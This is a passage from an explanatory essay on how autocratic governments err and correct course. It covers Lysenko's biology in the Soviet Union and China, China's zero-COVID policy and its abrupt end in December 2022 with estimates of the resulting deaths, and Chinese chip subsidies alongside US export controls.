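Ordinary field trials could have settled the claim about yields. Agronomists sow treated and untreated seed on neighbouring plots at many sites, then use statistics to separate a real difference from the effects of soil and weather. Lysenko rejected statistics and relied on questionnaires that asked collective farm managers to judge how much the treatment had added. Once the government had ordered them to use it, managers had good reason to report a gain. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, an article in a popular magazine, reports that the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed trial results in 1935 and found a gain of about 4 kilograms per hectare. Lysenko had claimed about twenty times as much. Soviet wheat fields commonly yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, so Konstantinov's figure amounts to roughly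 half a per cent. The treatment also took a great deal of labour and could stop seeds from germinating.

### The party takes a side

Stalin had begun forcing peasants into collective farms, and the leadership wanted a quick remedy for the damage this did to agriculture. In November 1929 four specialists called vernalisation promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 anyway. That August a party decree gave breeders three or four years to produce a new variety. Joravsky (1963), in *Soviet Marxism and Biology*, calls the decree momentous because standard breeding could not meet its deadline. Lysenko said he could breed a variety in two or three years, and whenever a promise failed he made a new one.

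Some scientists helped Lysenko at first. Vavilov praised vernalisation at an international congress in 1932 because it could make plants from different climates flower at the same time, so he could cross them. After the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the agriculture minister asked Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and he did.

Scientific objections soon stopped mattering, which Joravsky traces to a circular argument. Stalin's version of Marxism put practice above theory, and party leaders decided what counted as success in practice. They had already endorsed Lysenko's farming methods, so by this argument his biology had to be right. Konstantinov's trials could not overturn this conclusion because scientists had no authority to interpret the results.

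When vernalisation gave disappointing results, Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as the Great Purge began. Geneticists criticised his experiments in detail at a week-long debate in December 1936, and the agricultural academy then increased the geneticists' funding. But between 1936 and 1938 the regime shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members, including its president, who had succeeded Vavilov. Lysenko took over as president. After a second debate in 1939, party officials rebuked Lysenko for using his position against opponents but agreed with his criticism of genetics. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. At least ten leading researchers from his plant institute were shot or died in prison, twelve spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

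Even so, the state had not yet fully committed to Lysenko. Schools and universities still taught genetics, and biologists still published criticism of him. Until 1948 the party could have dropped him with little more than embarrassment, though it could not have undone the deaths.

### August 1948

Geneticists regained ground after the war, when science had more prestige and the alliance with Britain and the United States had reopened contacts abroad. In 1945 Anton Zhebrak, a plant geneticist with influence in the government, asked Western colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. The Western scientists published critical reviews and translated one of Lysenko's books into English so that other biologists could judge it.

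In 1947 the Cold War made these foreign friends a liability. Stalin also had to explain another famine, which had killed about two million people. In late 1946 he had given Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat, and Lysenko had promised him yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when the best ordinary wheat reached 2,000 in exceptional conditions. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin to ask for protection against the geneticists, and Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's view was the only scientific one in biology.

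Some party officials still disagreed with Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Central Committee's science section, criticised him in a talk to other officials, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Lysenkoism in Biology*. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. Zhdanov, whose father was one of Stalin's closest colleagues, then had to write a letter of repentance.

Stalin edited and approved the speech in which Lysenko announced the new line at a session of the agricultural academy. Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lysenko*, an account by the biologist Zhores Medvedev, records that Stalin received Lysenko on 27 July, four days before the speech, to approve it. In the draft, Stalin mocked a claim that all science has a class character, asking in the margin about mathematics, but he let the attack on genetics stand. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young 1978) notes that as early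 as 1906 Stalin had written that theories of inherited adaptation were replacing those of Darwin's strict followers. People may have been too afraid to tell Stalin a good deal, but he knew that most geneticists thought Lysenko was wrong, and he preferred his own view.

About 700 people attended the session, and only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Joseph Rapoport, who studied chemicals that cause mutations, refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's school. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost their stocks of mutant organisms.

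Accounts of Lysenkoism often say that 3,000 biologists were dismissed, imprisoned or killed. That figure is plausible only if it covers very different kinds of harm. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, wrote that 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their posts in autumn 1948. He estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions after that year's session, including many who kept working in lower posts. Most of the known killings came earlier, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that exact numbers for the Great Purge are unavailable. A single figure for all of these harms hides the fact that people were mainly dismissed in 1948, not arrested.

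### Why correction took until 1965

Lysenko's position was already weakening when Stalin died in March 1953. Reports of his failures had reached Stalin, the party had expelled his chief ideologist, Isaak Prezent, and a botanical journal had published a critical article with Stalin's permission. But Khrushchev believed Lysenko's new promises, partly because he had toured an experimental farm with impressive-looking results.

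In October 1955 three biologists organised a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. More than 300 scientists signed what became known as the "Letter of Three Hundred", including the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and senior figures in the nuclear and space programmes. Khrushchev reportedly called it outrageous. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, but he remained Khrushchev's adviser and became president again in 1961.

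Meanwhile, scientists in safer fields sheltered genetics. Physics institutes set up genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, beyond the control of Lysenko's allies. *History of Leningrad Mathematics in the first half of the 20th century* (2018) credits the mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov with getting Leningrad University to resume teaching genetics well before Moscow did. A new genetics institute opened in Siberia under Nikolai Dubinin, one of Lysenko's leading opponents. But in a June 1959 speech, Khrushchev praised Lysenko and reprimanded the Siberian scientists for appointing Dubinin, according to *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008). Joravsky observed in 1963 that Khrushchev and the Central Committee had twice disclaimed any competence to judge biology. They still supported Lysenko, on the grounds that his farming methods worked.

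The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, partly because agriculture had stagnated, and Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics in 1965. The change came from a party body strong enough to dismiss its leader, not from an election or a court, and nobody could have dismissed Stalin. This is some evidence that institutionalised autocracies correct errors better than personalist ones, but it is not very strong, since Lysenko fell mainly because Khrushchev, his patron, did. About 29 years passed between Konstantinov's analysis and the change of policy. Even then, Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts, and the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

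### Why physics was spared

After August 1948 officials also began planning a conference on ideological problems in physics, according to International Socialism. Ideologists hoped to condemn quantum theory and relativity, but the leadership cancelled the conference because it needed physicists to build an atomic bomb. According to a review in Australian Book Review, the physicists had lavish funding and were free to explore any theory, and Stalin's instruction was to leave them alone because "we can always shoot them later". The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

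A failed bomb test is obvious, so Soviet officials could not have hidden one from Stalin, who was waiting for the result. If he had replaced his physicists with loyal incompetents, he would have learned of the mistake only when the bomb failed. The prospect of the test therefore protected physics months before it took place.

The contrast suggests that autocracies make their worst mistakes where results are slow to appear or easy to fake. Mathematics and economics seem to fit this pattern, since any trained mathematician can check a proof, whereas economic policies can take years to show their effects. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) finds that Soviet mathematics kept pace with the rest of the world while economics nearly disappeared as an academic discipline. But economists also had opinions about the party's policies, which was dangerous however quickly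 results appeared.

Lysenko's own record fits less well. A wheat trial produces results in one season, and Konstantinov had his by 1935. The government had these reliable results but acted on unreliable ones. Physics also differed from biology in that American bombs had already shown that the theory worked, and Stalin cared more about having a bomb than about philosophical purity. Two fields are too few to separate these explanations. The safest conclusion is that feedback protects a decision when the ruler cannot avoid seeing the results and will lose something he values if they are bad.

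Biology was not typical of Soviet science either. Siegelbaum counts five academic disputes that the party settled between 1947 and 1951, and the other four, in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy, had less clear-cut outcomes. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) concludes that repression did not cause a general decline in Soviet science.

### Eastern Europe and China

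Almost all communist governments had schools and universities teach Lysenko's biology after 1948, but its influence varied. It had little effect on research in East Germany, where the geneticist Hans Stubbe resisted it and scientists had contact with institutes in West Berlin. Hungarian scientists were criticising it by 1953, and the Polish press stopped promoting it after 1956, but it lasted until the mid-1960s in Romania. These were all autocracies under Soviet influence, so regime type alone cannot explain the differences. Access to independent scientists, as in East Germany, may be part of the explanation.

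In China, Lysenko's followers dominated biology from 1949 until 1956, when the government rehabilitated genetics. But his claim that plants of the same species do not compete with one another did its greatest damage afterwards. In his 1948 report, he criticised Darwin for accepting Malthus's "reactionary theory" of population. If wheat plants did not compete for light, water and nutrients, farmers could sow them much closer together. Mao's government promoted close planting during the Great Leap Forward, and *Stamping Out Science, 1948*, an article in The Scientist, reports wide agreement that Lysenko's ideas contributed to the famine. It is hard to separate their contribution from the effects of less sown land, fewer farm workers and excessive procurement. Rehabilitating genetics did not prevent the mistake, because by 1958 agronomists could not safely contradict a party campaign.

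### Party, foreign policy and rival scientists

Valery Soyfer, a biologist who wrote a well-known history of Lysenkoism, blames it on the party's intervention in science. Nikolai Krementsov puts more weight on foreign policy and on scientists who used the party for their own ends. In the account he wrote with deJong-Lambert, geneticists and Lysenkoists both sought patrons among officials and claimed to be the true Marxists and Darwinists. Geneticists did well while Britain and America were Soviet allies and lost when those countries became enemies. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of a book by the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, presents a third view, that Lysenko's early work on vernalisation was promising but went wrong under a policy of seeking quick practical results.

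The timing of the 1948 decision supports Krementsov's account. Borinskaya and colleagues agree that the Cold War mattered, but they think Lysenko was bound to win anyway, because Stalin shared his view of heredity and needed someone to blame for the famine. The regime still matters in Krementsov's account. Scientists in democracies also look for political patrons, but those patrons can usually offer money and jobs, not the arrest of rivals or a ban on their subject. The physicist J. D. Bernal was a prominent defender of Lysenko in Britain, and Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s, but genetics continued in both countries.

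Democracies have also acted on bad theories of heredity. Lysenko's supporters attacked genetics for its links to eugenics, the attempt to improve populations by controlling who has children, and Young thinks much of that criticism was fair. The Soviet Union banned eugenics in 1930. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927, and some states continued into the 1970s. Geneticists could criticise these laws openly, and some did, but the victims were mostly poor or confined to institutions and had little political influence. Open criticism kept genetics alive as a science in the United States, but it did not quickly end the sterilisations.

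### People, training and harvests

The Soviet Union recovered part of what it had lost. Vavilov's seed collection survived, and some geneticists returned from the jobs where they had taken refuge. But the country could not replace those who had died or quickly train the students who had never learned the subject. The first Soviet genetics textbook after the 1948 session appeared in 1963. Between those years, researchers abroad discovered the structure of DNA and began to decipher the genetic code. Young, who met former biologists in the Soviet Union in 1971, writes that generations of medical students had learned no genetics.

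The evidence that Lysenko's methods damaged harvests is weaker than his reputation suggests. Young reports that the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins found no apparent harm to wheat yields, though they did find an estimate that one of the methods, planting in clusters, had wasted a billion roubles. Joravsky, who thinks none of the methods had real merit, would explain the yields by farmers quietly abandoning them. Breeders also kept using genetics under another name. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov's, developed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods and told the 1948 session that he had followed Michurin.

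Even if yields did not fall under Lysenkoism, they might have risen faster without it. Nobody can know what varieties Vavilov's institute would have produced if its staff had lived and its budget had stayed intact. Comparisons with other countries do not settle the question, because collectivisation and the war also held back Soviet farms.

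## Zero-COVID in China and the unprepared exit of December 2022

Unlike the Great Leap Forward and Lysenko's biology, which were bad bets from the start, Zero-COVID worked well for about two years. The policy was the Chinese government's attempt to stamp out every outbreak of the new coronavirus. A more contagious variant then made it unworkable, but the government kept it for most of 2022 before abandoning it in about ten days. Probably more than a million people died in the following two months.

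### Testing, health codes and time to prepare

*China's Changing COVID-19 Policies* (Xu, 2023) describes how the zero-COVID system grew out of the first outbreak. In January 2020 the government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 10 million people, for more than two months. Officials turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 temporary hospitals with about 14,000 beds, where they isolated people with mild symptoms. Testing capacity in the surrounding province rose from 300 tests a day to more than 50,000 in two months. People across the country eventually needed a green health code on their phones to enter most buildings. When a test found an infection, officials quarantined that person's contacts, and often the contacts of those contacts. If the virus had already spread, they could test a whole city within days and lock it down.

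In 2020 and 2021, mainland China's excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times) was among the lowest of 74 countries, according to *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *Short- and Medium-Term Impacts of Lockdowns on Non-COVID-19 Mortality in China* (2021), which draws on death registries covering 300 million people, finds that deaths from causes other than COVID-19 fell by 4.6 per cent outside Wuhan early in the pandemic. Exports grew by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The Communist Party presented the success of zero-COVID as proof that its system was better than Western democracy, which later made the policy harder to drop.

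Zero-COVID was partly a way to delay an irreversible step. Once a government lifts its controls and most people catch the virus, it cannot go back to suppression. Keeping the controls is worth the daily harm if the government uses the time to vaccinate people and stock medicine. In 2020, when nobody knew whether a vaccine would work, delaying was a good bet. By late 2021, the value of delaying depended on how the government was using the time.

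China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021 (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*). It used Chinese vaccines made from inactivated virus, and regulators never approved the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines, except for expatriates. In a Hong Kong study, two doses of CoronaVac, one of the Chinese vaccines, prevented only about 55 per cent of COVID deaths among people over 80, but a third dose raised protection to over 90 per cent. The shortage of boosters among the old therefore probably mattered more than the refusal of foreign vaccines.

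### From Shanghai to the party congress

The Omicron variant, which emerged in late 2021, was less deadly but spread much faster. In January 2022 Shanghai could still contain an outbreak by closing a single milk-tea shop. In March its officials tried 48-hour restrictions, neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and argued that a full lockdown would damage the national and world economy. The virus kept spreading. Under pressure from Beijing, the city's party secretary, Li Qiang, imposed a lockdown that lasted about two months and left residents short of food. Thornton (2023) writes in *The A4 Movement* that this reversal showed the rest of the country that Beijing would not tolerate milder methods. By May the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over 51 outbreaks.

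The Politburo Standing Committee published accounts of only three of its weekly meetings in 2022. In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei treats each account as a deliberate signal. At the 17 March meeting, the general secretary, Xi Jinping, said that "victory comes from perseverance" and warned that officials who let outbreaks get out of control would be punished. China Daily's *Xi requires swift containment of latest COVID-19 outbreaks* (2022) reported that he also asked for "maximum effect" at "minimum cost". *March 17 2022 CCP Politburo Standing Committee meeting* (2022), an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, found no sign of a move towards living with the virus.

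On 5 May, with Shanghai still locked down, Xi said that the party's nature determined the zero-COVID policy, and he told members to struggle against all speech and actions that distorted, questioned or rejected it. China Media Project's *Doubling Down on Dynamic Zero* (2022) notes that the official account relied heavily on words like "persistence" and "unshakeable". On 28 July the full Politburo added that officials should measure the policy's costs in political terms.

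The central government warned against overreaction, and in June it listed nine things local officials should not do. But officials had seen thousands of colleagues punished for outbreaks, so testing everyone every two or three days was safer for them. Xu interprets the mass testing as a kind of strike by overworked bureaucrats who would not do the more careful work of tracing, but fear of punishment is a simpler explanation.

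False harvest reports misled Beijing from 1958 to 1960, but in 2022 much of the evidence was public. Omicron had overwhelmed Hong Kong by March. That month Zeng Guang, a leading scientist at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said that zero-COVID could not "remain unchanged forever". In May, Cai and colleagues used a model in *Nature Medicine* to project 1.55 million deaths within six months if Omicron spread without further measures, and they recommended ways to reopen safely. Counting from March, Beijing took about eight months to reverse the policy.

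Before the party congress of 16 to 22 October, at which Xi won a third term as leader, up to 300 million people were living under some degree of lockdown. Reported infections began to rise in the second week of October, fell during the congress and the following week, then doubled the week after. Pei suggests that either local officials tightened controls to avoid embarrassing the leadership, or the health commission underreported cases.

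### The twenty measures, the protests and the end

On 10 November the Standing Committee approved twenty measures, which Pekingnology's *Full Text & Analysis* translates. Officials would stop tracing contacts of contacts, and a lockdown should normally cover a building or part of one. Four of the measures ordered local governments to prepare hospital beds, speed up boosters for the elderly, stockpile medicine and find out where vulnerable people lived. An exit needed these preparations, but the order came 26 days before it. The health commission insisted that it was not "opening up" and told officials to correct anyone who thought so.

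Few people knew how to interpret this. In Chongqing, daily trips on public transport fell from 2.75 million to 61,000 after the authorities relaxed controls, evidently because many people still feared the virus. As infections rose, several cities returned to lockdown. On 22 November, when the government reported nearly 29,000 local infections, a disease-control official still called for "more resolute and decisive measures", according to China Daily.

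Two days later a fire in an Urumqi apartment building killed at least ten people. Many people blamed lockdown barriers, but the authorities denied there were any. On 26 and 27 November protesters gathered in at least 39 cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. Pei thinks Xi decided to end zero-COVID at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. He infers this partly from two front-page commentaries in *People's Daily* under a pen name reserved for the leadership's views. The 27 November commentary promised to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly", and the next day's did not mention it.

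On 7 December the government issued ten new measures, which let people with mild cases stay at home and dropped the test requirement for public transport. It scrapped the travel-tracking app six days later, according to DW's *How China's COVID protests challenged Xi Jinping* (2022). Officials stopped using the phrase "zero-COVID" without announcing that the policy was over.

### Money, the congress or the protests

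The cost of zero-COVID was a strong reason to end it. Pei estimates that the policy added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to public health spending in 2022, and cites an estimate that another year of mass testing and quarantine centres would have cost about 700 billion yuan. Economists at the bank Nomura calculated that in November lockdowns covered areas producing more than a fifth of China's GDP. Local governments' income from land sales and similar sources fell 27 per cent, and the property slump caused much of the fall. This was a better sign of trouble than the gap between their spending and their income. They were spending nearly twice what they took in, but they normally rely on transfers from Beijing.

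But economic pressure does not explain the timing. The economy did worst in the second quarter, when it barely grew, yet the leaders hardened their position in May and July. Pei argues that they would not risk losing control of the virus before the party congress. They began to relax the rules after the congress, more than two weeks before the protests, so the protests cannot have started the change.

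The protests of November 2022 probably sped up the exit. In *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, the journalist William Zheng quotes an unnamed health official who described an earlier plan to start reopening after the national legislature met in March 2023 and to finish by September. That would have left time to vaccinate more old people and avoided winter, when respiratory viruses spread more easily. Zheng's sources also say that leaders from Shanghai and Guangdong had urged the party to rethink. Thornton, like Pei, thinks the protests affected the timing but were not the main cause.

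Xu disagrees because he thinks the protests were too small and scattered to matter much. He thinks the elite had probably agreed by early 2022 to end zero-COVID and was waiting for the congress. As evidence, he cites the leadership's tolerance of dissent in Shanghai and the later promotion of Li Qiang to premier. This evidence is weak, because Xi may just as well have promoted Li for carrying out the lockdown. But if Xu is right, the lack of preparation is harder to excuse, because the leaders would have known for most of the year that an exit was coming.

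The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) suggests another motive, that the leaders wanted the wave of infections to pass before the legislature met in March. That conflicts with the official's account of a plan to begin after the meeting. The leaders may also have had less choice than these accounts imply, since the virus was already spreading intensively before they lifted the controls, according to the World Health Organization.

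Most plausibly, Omicron and its costs made an exit necessary, the congress delayed it, and the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one.

### Why nobody prepared

Doctors had urged the government to prepare, but Pei finds little evidence that it took even basic steps during 2022. His explanation is that Xi had tied zero-COVID to the party's nature and told members to fight the policy's critics, so any preparation for its end could look like doubt. Even stocking up on fever medicine, adding hospital beds or pressing old people to get vaccinated might seem disloyal. An official who prepared took an immediate personal risk and would benefit only if Xi abandoned the policy, while doing nothing left him in the same position as everyone else.

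This problem differs from information distortion because a ruler can receive accurate reports and still find the country unready if his subordinates are afraid to act on them. It also weakens the case for autocratic speed, since the power to end a policy overnight is much less useful if nobody could safely plan for its end.

Pei infers this motive from published speeches and from the state of the country in December. He names no official who held back medicine for fear of seeming disloyal. Vaccination seems unlikely to have been suspect, because it was official policy throughout. Xi called for more research on vaccines and medicines in his March speech, and the State Council's published account of the 10 November meeting included a call for more vaccination of key groups. The taboo probably covered only planning for the end of the controls.

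When that day came, 76.6 per cent of the 36 million people over 80 had received at least one dose and 40 per cent had received a booster, according to Zheng. That left more than 8 million people in the most vulnerable age group unvaccinated and over 21 million without a booster. Fear of seeming disloyal explains this only in part. Chinese authorities had at first offered the vaccines mainly to adults under 60, and old people in a country with almost no virus had little reason to hurry. Hong Kong had the same problem, although it offered an mRNA vaccine as well as CoronaVac. Pei's account is more convincing on the missing medicine, hospital beds and timetable, which were entirely up to officials.

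The government's treatment of foreign medicine supports Pei's view that politics mattered, though not conclusively. China kept refusing Western mRNA vaccines during the wave, and in January 2023 it left Pfizer's antiviral drug Paxlovid out of the national insurance scheme. Pei thinks the leaders were protecting their image, but Chinese officials said Pfizer had asked too high a price.

### Counting the dead

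The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January, about 82,000 by mid-February and 121,000 by early May. These figures left out people who died at home. The authorities had also disbanded the national testing system in December and twice changed the criteria for a COVID death. Researchers therefore had to estimate the toll indirectly.

Du and colleagues estimated that the outbreak killed 1.41 million people, with a plausible range of 1.14 to 1.73 million, and that more than half of the dead were over 80. They used China CDC's tests of a panel of 420,000 people, which suggested that about 90 per cent of the population caught the virus within 35 days. They then simulated a population with China's age structure and vaccination record and applied published fatality rates. If overcrowded hospitals raised the death rate at the peak as much as they had in Hong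 Kong, their estimate would rise to 2.11 million.

*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. The study used obituaries that three universities published for all their staff, including pensioners. At the two universities in Beijing, deaths in December were about five times the expected number. These deaths moved closely with Baidu searches for words such as "crematorium", so the researchers used searches to estimate deaths in other provinces.

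The economists Guojun He, Shuo Li and Yucheng Quan (2025) also used death notices, according to *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. They followed 10,705 people over 65, including academicians, senior party leaders and delegates to national political bodies, from January 2017 to March 2023. Deaths in this group rose in the third week after the exit and peaked in the last week of 2022 at about eleven times the normal rate. The economists applied the increase for each age group and sex to the whole population over 65, which gave a lower bound of 1.44 million deaths and an exploratory upper bound of 2.56 million.

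They call 1.44 million a lower bound because the elite gets better medical care than other people. But according to the same summary, the highest-ranking members had often survived with more severe illnesses. An 85-year-old academician may therefore have been frailer than an 85-year-old farmer, in which case the true figure could be below 1.44 million.

Fung and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found four national estimates of excess deaths, from 0.71 to 1.87 million, all from studies they rated at high risk of bias. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. The reviewers gave their top rating to two studies that used official death registers from parts of Shanghai. One district registered 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, compared with about 7,650 expected. Shanghai's population is older than most of China's, so these rates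 do not apply nationally, but they show that the wave was enormous.

Some estimates are lower. Ioannidis and colleagues projected 153,000 to 249,000 COVID deaths in their main scenarios, using fatality rates from South Korea and Hong Kong. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) used official yearbooks and found fewer deaths than expected given China's ageing population, though more in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021. Annual totals measure the wave poorly because it lasted about five weeks and fell across two calendar years. Most of the evidence points to between one and two million deaths, roughly ten to twenty times the official count at the time.

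Even so, China came out of the pandemic better than many countries. He, Li and Quan find that India's cumulative mortality was 42 to 162 per cent higher than China's, and Du and colleagues put China's toll at about 1,014 deaths per million people, less than a third of the American rate. But the exit reversed much of what zero-COVID had gained. Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died under the policy and about 713,000 more after it, a net saving of some 767,000 lives. Their figure for the exit's toll is the lowest of the four national estimates, and with 1.41 million the saving almost disappears. Suppression was still worthwhile, because it delayed infection until vaccines were available and the virus was milder. However, Japan, which has an older population and never attempted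 zero-COVID on China's scale, reported only 603 deaths per million.

### How other places left zero-COVID

Australia and New Zealand had also kept the virus out for long periods, and both prepared before letting it in. In mid-2021 the Australian government published a plan that tied each stage of reopening to the share of adults vaccinated, with thresholds of 70 and 80 per cent. New Zealand's government announced in October 2021 that it would give up elimination, and set a target of vaccinating 90 per cent of eligible people. Both countries reached their targets before Omicron spread widely. By March 2022, 90 per cent of Australians over 60 had received two doses. In the worst 52 days of its first Omicron wave Australia lost 137 people per million, according to Du and colleagues, while China lost about 1,000 per million in roughly two months.

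At Australia's rate, China would have lost about 190,000 people in its first wave instead of some 1.4 million. That rate understates Australia's losses, because COVID killed about 10,000 people there over the whole of 2022, or nearly 400 per million. At that higher rate, China would have lost about 550,000 people. Australia has more doctors and nurses per person, so better preparation would not have closed the whole gap, but it could probably have saved several hundred thousand people in China.

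Autocracies can also plan an exit from COVID suppression. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and many political scientists class the country as an autocracy. In June 2021 three ministers explained in a newspaper article how the country would live with COVID, and by the end of August the government had fully vaccinated 80 per cent of the population. Singapore had recorded about 1,700 COVID deaths by the end of 2022, or roughly 300 per million. Its leaders had never presented suppression as a test of loyalty, so officials could openly discuss ending it.

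Taiwan, a democracy, gave up suppression in spring 2022, several months after Australia and New Zealand. About a quarter of Taiwanese people over 75 had still not had two doses, and more than 14,000 people died of COVID in Taiwan that year, about 600 per million. Taiwan had elections and a free press but still did not get enough old people vaccinated, probably in part because its early success had reduced demand for vaccines, as early success had in China.

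Hong Kong, whose leaders Beijing appoints, did worse. Only 49 per cent of its people over 60 had received two doses when Omicron broke through the city's controls in early 2022, and 1,166 people per million died in 52 days. Mainland leaders had this warning from inside their own country nine months before they ended zero-COVID.

Six places are too few to isolate the effect of regime type, and Hong Kong and the mainland are not independent cases. Vaccination rates among the elderly predict deaths better than regime type does. Regime type may still affect whether a government can publicly admit that its policy will end, as Australia, New Zealand and Singapore did months in advance.

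A country's political system also affects how much it learns from a crisis afterwards. Australia and New Zealand both held public inquiries into their handling of the pandemic. In February 2023, China's Politburo Standing Committee called the country's exit from zero-COVID a "miracle in the history of human civilization". The Chinese government has not released the national death records that could settle how many people died.

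## Chips: Chinese subsidies, American controls and reversals on both sides

The Chinese government has spent heavily on a domestic chip industry since 2014, and nobody yet knows whether the bet will succeed. The Great Leap Forward and zero-COVID are easier to judge because their results are in, but observers can at least judge chip policy without hindsight. Chips also allow a closer comparison with a democracy. Between 2022 and 2026, American officials repeatedly decided which processors Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, could sell to China, while Chinese officials decided which of them to let in.

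### The Big Fund and its failures

In 2014 Beijing adopted the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The same year it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, and a second raised about 204 billion in 2019. The third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the central government, state banks and state-owned companies, Fortune (2024) reported. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) puts all state-led investment in chips, including money from outside the fund, at more than $150 billion by 2024.

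Buying shares makes part of the bet reversible, because the fund can sell them. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported that it began selling in early 2026, when its earlier phases reached their planned exit period. But local governments also backed some companies that never made anything, and shares in those companies can't be sold.

The most notorious was HSMC, which announced a 128-billion-yuan factory in Wuhan in 2017. It promised to make 14-nanometre chips and then more advanced 7-nanometre ones, which would have put it close to the world's leaders. Its founders had no record in the industry, but a district government supported them, and they hired a former research chief of Taiwan's leading chipmaker to run the company. By late 2019 an unpaid subcontractor had gone to court. In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project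 was short of money and might stall. HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having produced a chip.

Tsinghua Unigroup was a much bigger company. It had borrowed heavily to buy chip designers and build memory factories, and in November 2020 it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond. A court began restructuring roughly 200 billion yuan of debt the next year, and state-backed investors took the group over in 2022. Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup had founded with the Big Fund, kept operating.

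Both failures became public, unlike the harvest failure of 1959. Bond investors learn of missed payments, and Chinese journalists wrote freely about the empty site in Wuhan. In October 2020 the national planning agency publicly criticised companies that were rushing into chips without experience, technology or staff. Beijing therefore learned of the problem roughly three years after HSMC's launch, and the losses were mostly financial.

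The corruption cases are more worrying because they involved the people who chose the investments. In July 2022 party investigators announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and several managers at the firm that invested its money. They also detained Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, who later received a suspended death sentence. Beijing kept the same strategy under new managers, and less than two years later it launched the fund's largest phase under a former planning official from the industry ministry. Chinese commentary summarised by the research firm China Policy urged the new management to tolerate more risk, invest earlier in companies' lives and fix its evaluation and pay systems. That advice is hard to follow after a purge, because managers who have watched colleagues go to prison have good reason to buy shares in large, safe companies, which need the money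 least.

### Targets missed and capacity gained

In 2015 the Chinese government announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten sectors, including chips. An advisory body turned it into more than 250 formally non-binding targets. Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's chips by 2020 but supplied 16.6 per cent. They were also to supply half of its chipmaking equipment by then, but had reached only 16 per cent by late 2024.

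The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor the security effects of trade with China, thinks these misses understate what China achieved, since the targets assumed a far more competitive industry than it had. That seems right, but the unrealistic targets are themselves evidence of a problem, because the commission suspects that planners raised some targets across the programme to fit political goals. Unlike in 1958, officials did not then report that they had met them.

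The gains are largest in older types of chip, at 28 nanometres and above, which go into cars, appliances and most other electronics. Chinese companies' share of world capacity for these logic chips rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. SMIC, a state-backed foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), became the third-largest in the world in early 2024, with 6 per cent of global foundry revenue. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the party-run Global Times, puts SMIC's monthly capacity at 1.12 million wafers in September 2026, up a tenth in a year. Some of this growth may prove wasteful, since Chinese capacity in older chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023.

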